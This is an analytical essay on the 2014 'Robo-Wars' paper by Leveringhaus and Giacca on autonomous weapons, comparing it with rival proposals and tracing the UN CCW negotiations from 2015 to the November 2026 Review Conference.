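By 2022 Leveringhaus's main objection to autonomous weapons was risk, which was also the first objection in the ethics chapter of "Robo-Wars". He expected armed forces to use them against tanks, submarines and radar stations, and worried about accidents. An autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, and it is unclear how anyone would regain control of it after the war. He called deployment "with few exceptions, morally reckless". "Robo-Wars" had placed autonomous weapons on a continuum with precision-guided ones, but he argued in a later chapter, summarised in the University of Surrey's *Dr Alex Leveringhaus*, that the two are not on a par.

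Leveringhaus's view of a ban changed much less. He opened the 2016 book with the same doubt about definitions that he had raised in 2013. In the 2017 post, he opposed development but didn't call for a legal ban. In 2022, he responded to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who had called such weapons "morally repugnant" and wanted international law to prohibit them. Leveringhaus wrote that repugnance alone would not justify a ban, and left the legal question for another occasion.

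### Status quo, ban or moratorium

In "Robo-Wars", Leveringhaus and Giacca compare three existing policies before they offer their own. The first is to keep the law as it is and apply it strictly. They like its emphasis on existing rules and weapons reviews, and its opposition to illegal uses. But they think a policy must also address matters outside the law, such as an arms race, terrorism in response to robotic weapons, and the effect on soldiers.

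Leveringhaus and Giacca credit the campaign for a ban with drawing attention to the weapons' technical failings and to ethics. They object to a ban partly on principle, because some uses could be lawful and a definition might also catch existing systems that nobody minds. They also object on political grounds, arguing that states that have invested heavily won't agree and, if they did, would fill the treaty with exceptions to protect their own weapons.

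These are reasons against banning all autonomous weapons, but much weaker reasons against banning only those that attack people. Leveringhaus and Giacca never consider this narrower ban as a separate option; the ICRC asked for one in 2021. They describe the case for a ban almost entirely in terms of distinction and proportionality, though their own argument about the trigger would have strengthened it.

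Leveringhaus and Giacca write that a moratorium reflects how complicated the subject is and might appeal to both sides. Again they expect states that have invested to refuse, and they complain that the moratorium's advocates are vague about what needs clarifying and "lack a concrete agenda". The complaint is unfair to Christof Heyns, who had proposed a panel with a list of tasks and a year to finish them. Reluctant states are a problem for any proposal that asks them to limit themselves, including the one in "Robo-Wars".

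### What Leveringhaus and Giacca recommend

Their alternative has three steps. First, governments and armed forces should work out what robotic weapons are for and when their use is legal. Second, designers and armed forces should make sure that someone is always responsible. It must be clear who programmed a robot and why it did what it did, and a "black box" that records its actions might help to prosecute war crimes. Finally, robots should support human decisions rather than replace them, above all when operators are under great stress.

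The final recommendations are more detailed, and Leveringhaus and Giacca sort them by who should act:

- States should make designers take law and ethics into account at every stage, aim for better compliance than before, and review new military technologies periodically. They should also analyse the risks, from hacking to the ways in which a weaker enemy might respond.
- Manufacturers and the military should give priority to human oversight. Operators must be able to override the robot at any stage of its deployment, and individuals must be answerable for deploying it.
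- States and the military should together develop a "standard of care" that says where and for what purposes they may use robotic weapons. They should prevent uses that undercut the standard, and assign responsibility for each weapon to a person or group in the chain of command.

This list of recommendations omits the black box, the strategy for peace and the advice on integrating operators. The most serious omission is the rule against autonomous attacks on people. Leveringhaus and Giacca may have expected the standard of care to include this rule, since the standard must limit the purposes of the weapons. But a minister who read only the recommendations would not learn about it.

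### How close this comes to a ban

Requiring that operators be able to override a weapon at any stage rules out weapons with the operator out of the loop, which Leveringhaus and Giacca call "not desirable". If manufacturers and armed forces followed the advice in "Robo-Wars" faithfully, they would build hardly any of the weapons that Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit.

"Robo-Wars" can consistently reject a ban on all autonomous weapons and still oppose some of them, especially since it defines the category so broadly. The real disagreement is over means. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that join it, calling a weapon "not desirable" places no obligation on anyone. The phrase is also weak for weapons that the preceding chapters describe as excessively risky and, if they attack people, wrong. It would have been more consistent to recommend that states prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons,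 or at least those that attack people, and regulate the rest case by case.

An override may not be much use in practice either. In 2022 Leveringhaus conceded that an operator's ability to use one might be "vanishingly small", presumably because some of these weapons act so fast. An override also needs a working communications link, which is hard to guarantee under water or when an enemy is jamming signals. "Robo-Wars" sets no minimum for how much time or information the operator must have.

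### Müller and Simpson's alternative

The November 2014 memo by Müller and Simpson, *Killer Robots: Regulate, Don't Ban*, is much more favorable to autonomous weapons than "Robo-Wars". Müller and Simpson compare the weapons to medicines. A regulator tests a drug and licenses it if the benefits justify the side effects, and a doctor who follows the guidelines is not to blame when a patient suffers a side effect. They want an international agency to set technical standards for autonomous weapons and national bodies to license them. A manufacturer who distributes a weapon below the standard would be guilty of a war crime.

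To get a licence, a weapon would have to expose civilians to less risk than humans do when they pursue the same military targets. Müller and Simpson thought some weapons would soon meet this standard, for instance against tanks, which have a distinctive heat signature. Even then, they would allow autonomous killing only for a compelling military reason, because remote control protects one's own soldiers equally well. They accepted three such reasons: the fight is too fast for humans, there are too many machines for humans to control, or nobody can guarantee the communication link.

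In these situations, an operator could hardly override the weapon. Müller and Simpson would therefore allow some of the weapons that Leveringhaus and Giacca call undesirable, including weapons that kill people. Leveringhaus and Giacca also want someone to be answerable at all times, but Müller argues in his 2016 chapter that a bridge built with due care may still collapse in a freak flood, and then nobody is to blame. He would accept rare cases like this in war too, and expects the robots' digital records to make them rarer than they are now. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), he and Simpson defend the weapons on the basis of just war theory, rather than simply by adding up the lives saved.

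Müller and Simpson's proposal has the advantage of a definite test and a body to apply it, while "Robo-Wars" leaves the content of its standard of care almost entirely open. But the comparison with medicines is doubtful. A health regulator protects its own public, whereas a national weapons regulator would be protecting mostly foreign civilians, and Müller and Simpson themselves observe that a country at war is tempted to shift risk onto them. A controlled trial of a war is also impossible. If the war would have happened anyway, civilians would still be better off with a weapon that endangers them less than soldiers do, but Müller concedes that autonomous weapons make war more likely in the short run.

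The two Oxford papers had little to do with each other. Müller cites "Robo-Wars" in 2016, but only as a source for the term "robotic weapons".

### Williams's criticism of the debate

John Williams, a professor of international relations at Durham, thought the whole discussion was too narrow. The preprint of his 2015 article mentions neither "Robo-Wars" nor its authors, so it is not a reply to them. Williams argues that regulators concentrate on the start of hostilities and the attack on a target, a focus they learned from the just war tradition. He argues that autonomous weapons will act too fast for anyone to control them at those moments, so the more useful questions come earlier: which missions suit such weapons, and whether a democracy should accept a military disadvantage to keep its armed forces accountable.

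Part of this criticism does not apply to Leveringhaus and Giacca, who also discuss design, the ethos of soldiers and the peace after a war. They would agree with Williams that autonomy is a matter of degree and that rules must depend on context. He also shares their doubts about a general ban, because he thinks nobody can clearly define which weapons it would cover.

Williams has a stronger point about who takes part in regulation. "Robo-Wars" addresses states, manufacturers and the military, but gives parliaments and voters no role. Williams hopes that public debate could produce either a cultural taboo at least as effective as a law or flexible limits for particular cases. He doesn't explain how a taboo in democracies would restrain other states. Still, Leveringhaus later shared some of Williams's concern. In 2022 he warned that autonomous weapons might make it considerably easier for governments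 to use force without public scrutiny, and called this troubling "for democratic reasons, and not just ethical ones".

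## What became of the proposals in the UN talks, 2014 to 2026

In mid-November 2014, about two weeks before the Oxford Martin School published "Robo-Wars", the parties to the CCW agreed to hold a second informal meeting of experts, with no mandate to negotiate, from 13 to 17 April 2015. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the experts were to "discuss the questions" raised by the weapons, and the chair would report under his own responsibility.

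### Evidence of the paper's influence

There is little sign that the paper affected the talks. Its only reference to the CCW is an endnote on the protocol that bans blinding lasers. Neither Leveringhaus nor Giacca was among the thirty academics and other specialists who gave presentations at the talks in April 2015. Wareham does not mention the paper in her session-by-session account of the debates, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

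Two of the people Leveringhaus and Giacca thank spoke at the talks. They were Christof Heyns and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft, where Leveringhaus held his second post. But an acknowledgement doesn't show who influenced whom, and Heyns had published his own proposals 18 months before the paper came out.

Giacca later joined the ICRC as a legal adviser on weapons, and the ICRC's position since 2021 resembles the paper's ethics chapter in some ways. But the ICRC was already urging states in April 2015 to consider legal and ethical limits to autonomy. Crediting its position to one adviser, or to a paper he co-wrote in an earlier job, would be a guess.

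Most of the paper's recommendations were in circulation before December 2014. A treaty had required weapons reviews since 1977. The US Department of Defense adopted a policy on "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in 2012, and the NGO Article 36 was already promoting meaningful human control. Where a later UN text resembles the paper, it is more likely that both drew on a common source than that the paper influenced the text.

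### Reviews and existing law in April 2015

Representatives of 90 countries came to the April meeting. The British position was close to what Leveringhaus and Giacca call preserving the status quo. British delegates saw no reason to think IHL could not deal with more automation, and they were "not convinced" that new guidelines or legislation would help. They listed ten questions that targeting staff ask before an attack, and said that even the technology envisaged for the future would not enable a robot to answer them. Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.

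Wareham thought the logical conclusion was a ban, since Britain would be giving up nothing it wanted. But "Robo-Wars" argues that a ban might also cover existing defences. Britain had a few that could run in automatic mode, though it said a person always set the limits.

As an interim step, the United States wanted the CCW to agree on a document about weapons reviews, such as a list of best practices or a political declaration. Germany suggested that states use the CCW to publish their review procedures. Either proposal would have suited the paper, which relies heavily on reviews.

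Other states were suspicious. Pakistan wanted a protocol banning the weapons. It called reviews a "purely national exercise" and feared that the talks would legitimise the weapons. India asked why states were discussing the matter in Geneva if they were going to leave it to national reviews. China asked why, if Article 36 was enough, states had gone on to create the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ICRC encouraged every state to carry out reviews, but warned that states might apply the law inconsistently and that reviews were no substitute for considering international limits.

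China's question is a problem for anyone who would rely on reviews alone. Leveringhaus and Giacca also want international standards of care, but they don't say how states that disagree about the law would agree on those standards.

### Control, responsibility and design

Human control was the most popular idea at the meeting, but delegates were far from agreeing on what it meant. Wareham counted 18 states that expressed interest in "meaningful human control" during the opening debate. France found the phrase too vague, India said its doubts had "deepened", and even Pakistan was "equally confused". The campaign saw requiring meaningful human control as another way to ban fully autonomous weapons, because a positive duty to keep control would have the same result as a negative duty not to use such weapons. States that opposed a ban therefore had a good reason to avoid the phrase.

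The United States preferred to talk about human judgment rather than control, with that judgment exercised throughout a weapon's development, acquisition and use. Suppose a captain studies an empty stretch of sea and switches on a gun that shoots down missiles by itself. Once it is on, he cannot stop it for ten minutes. He has used his judgment, but he has no control over the gun during that time.

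Leveringhaus and Giacca would not accept this gun, because they want operators to be able to override a robot "at any stage of its deployment". Germany came closest to their view. It would not accept a decision over life and death taken "solely by an autonomous system without any possibility for a human intervention". Its national policy ruled out developing or acquiring such weapons, which the paper only calls "not desirable".

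Delegates widely thought that people must answer for what the weapons do, but some doubted that the law could ensure it. Israel said that those who develop and use a weapon are responsible for making sure it operates lawfully. Norway worried about a gap in accountability, since nobody can hold a robot to account, and France wanted to look into criminal law. Belarus illustrated the problem with the example of a pensioner who puts her cat in the microwave. The "black box" that Leveringhaus and Giacca suggest would help establish what a robot did and perhaps why, but it could not make anyone guilty of a crime that nobody intended.

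Van den Hoven argued for "value-sensitive" design, in which engineers take ethics into account while they are still designing a system. He thought it unrealistic to expect technology to make the moral assessments that humans make. His proposal is very close to the paper's "design for responsibility", probably because of the shared Delft background. Wareham records only one direct response to van den Hoven's proposal, from Sierra Leone. The rest of that discussion was mostly about transparency.

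Greece raised the hardest question for the paper's ethical argument when it asked what the legal basis would be for prohibiting autonomous weapons if they could fully comply with IHL. Greece could think of only the Martens clause, an old provision under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no treaty does, and it doubted that this was enough. Russia, surprisingly, called the clause a significant barrier.

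Leveringhaus and Giacca think that if a trigger must be pulled, a human should pull it. If Greece was right, existing law does not clearly require this, no matter how strictly states apply it. States that agree with the moral argument would then need a new rule, which is a better reason for a treaty than any the paper considers.

### The 2019 principles and the Red Cross's position

The CCW's 2016 review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed that November.

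The principles share much with the paper's recommendations. They affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should operate the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Leveringhaus and Giacca similarly want someone in the chain of command to answer for each robot. Other principles cover weapons reviews, risk assessment from design to deployment, and protection against hacking and spoofing, which the paper lists among the technological risks.

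The principles are weaker than the paper's proposal on context. The paper proposes a standard that limits where and for what purposes armed forces may use robotic weapons. In the principles, the operational context is only one factor in deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs. States had agreed on the parts that restricted them least, and the principles include no duty to make an override possible and no rule against attacks on people.

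In May 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules that included much of what was missing. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. They would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians.

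Like Leveringhaus and Giacca, the ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons may be lawful and wants to keep them away from people. Its position is stricter in two respects. It would make attacks on people by these weapons illegal, whereas the paper says only that they "should not" happen. It would also require that humans be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The paper requires an override but does not require that it be available in time.

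"Robo-Wars" covers responsibility more fully than the ICRC's three main recommendations, none of which requires armed forces to name the person responsible for a weapon. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would indirectly help to assign responsibility, since it is hard to blame a commander for a strike he could not have foreseen.

### The rolling text, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text.

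According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version included a prohibition on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The phrase combines the control that campaigners wanted with the judgement that the United States preferred. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount vary, which is similar to the paper's case-by-case approach, though here it formed part of a prohibition.

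Delegates were still debating the meaning of the phrase in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). At the end of that session, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the text.

The December 2025 draft (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2026) would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL". States could have kept a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them afterwards.

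The rule's strictness depends largely on how "cannot" is interpreted. If a weapon is allowed because it could be used lawfully in an empty desert, as Leveringhaus and Giacca argue, the rule would prohibit very little.

The December draft also prohibited attacks on civilians. Such attacks are illegal with any weapon, so the prohibition added nothing to the law, and soldiers remained permissible targets. The draft was weaker than "Robo-Wars" on this point. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) therefore proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly and a rule that the others may target only objects that are military by nature.

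Responsibility was less controversial. In *Box V* (March 2026), the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, welcomed a passage saying that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The draft also mentioned a "chain of human command and control", as the 2019 principles had. In another statement, the campaign supported a paragraph on understanding a weapon's effects in its context of use, but wanted such provisions to become legal requirements.

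The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the agreed text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory committee the following week and called it "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the elements included a description of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and measures on risk reduction and responsibility. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

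Austria was much less pleased. Its delegate said that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. He still thought the text was a solid basis for negotiating a protocol.

In den Bosch did not mention an override in his summary. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate wanted it on record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This reading does not flatly contradict the paper's recommendation, because an operator can have the power to override a weapon without controlling it constantly. But if control means no more than existing law requires, a state could build the captain's gun and say it had complied.

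Russia told the preparatory committee that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In 2015 its delegates had said that the human factor should increase as weapons became more autonomous.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what came next. Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting negotiations, and seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to begin them. On the third day, the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), called on states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase that had divided delegates in 2015.

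Most states wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Although this is a campaigner's count, it fits the figure of nearly 100 in the Swissinfo report reprinted by Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The majority could not impose its view because decisions required consensus.

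The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports is corridor talk. He reports that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and that by Thursday evening delegates had marked every operative part of the negotiating proposal as disputed. On Friday, he writes, someone suggested a "framework protocol", which puzzled people because the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

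At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb but did not name the countries behind it, according to an AFP report published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

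States gave themselves two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it would be binding. The Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes the result the same way. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but granted that it could also be viewed less favourably. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed the result as a significant step forward.

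The mandate is weak, but it does not rule out a treaty. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. This is the two-part approach the ICRC has favoured since 2021, though its wording had disappeared from the text overnight.

Leveringhaus and Giacca predicted that states heavily invested in robotic weapons would not support a complete ban, and that prediction has held up well. But in 2026 Russia and the United States resisted measures much weaker than a complete ban, so they probably would not have accepted the paper's international standard of care either.

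Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now look for them outside the CCW, where no single government could block them. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia had already told the preparatory committee in September that discussing autonomous weapons in any forum other than the CCW would be "counterproductive".
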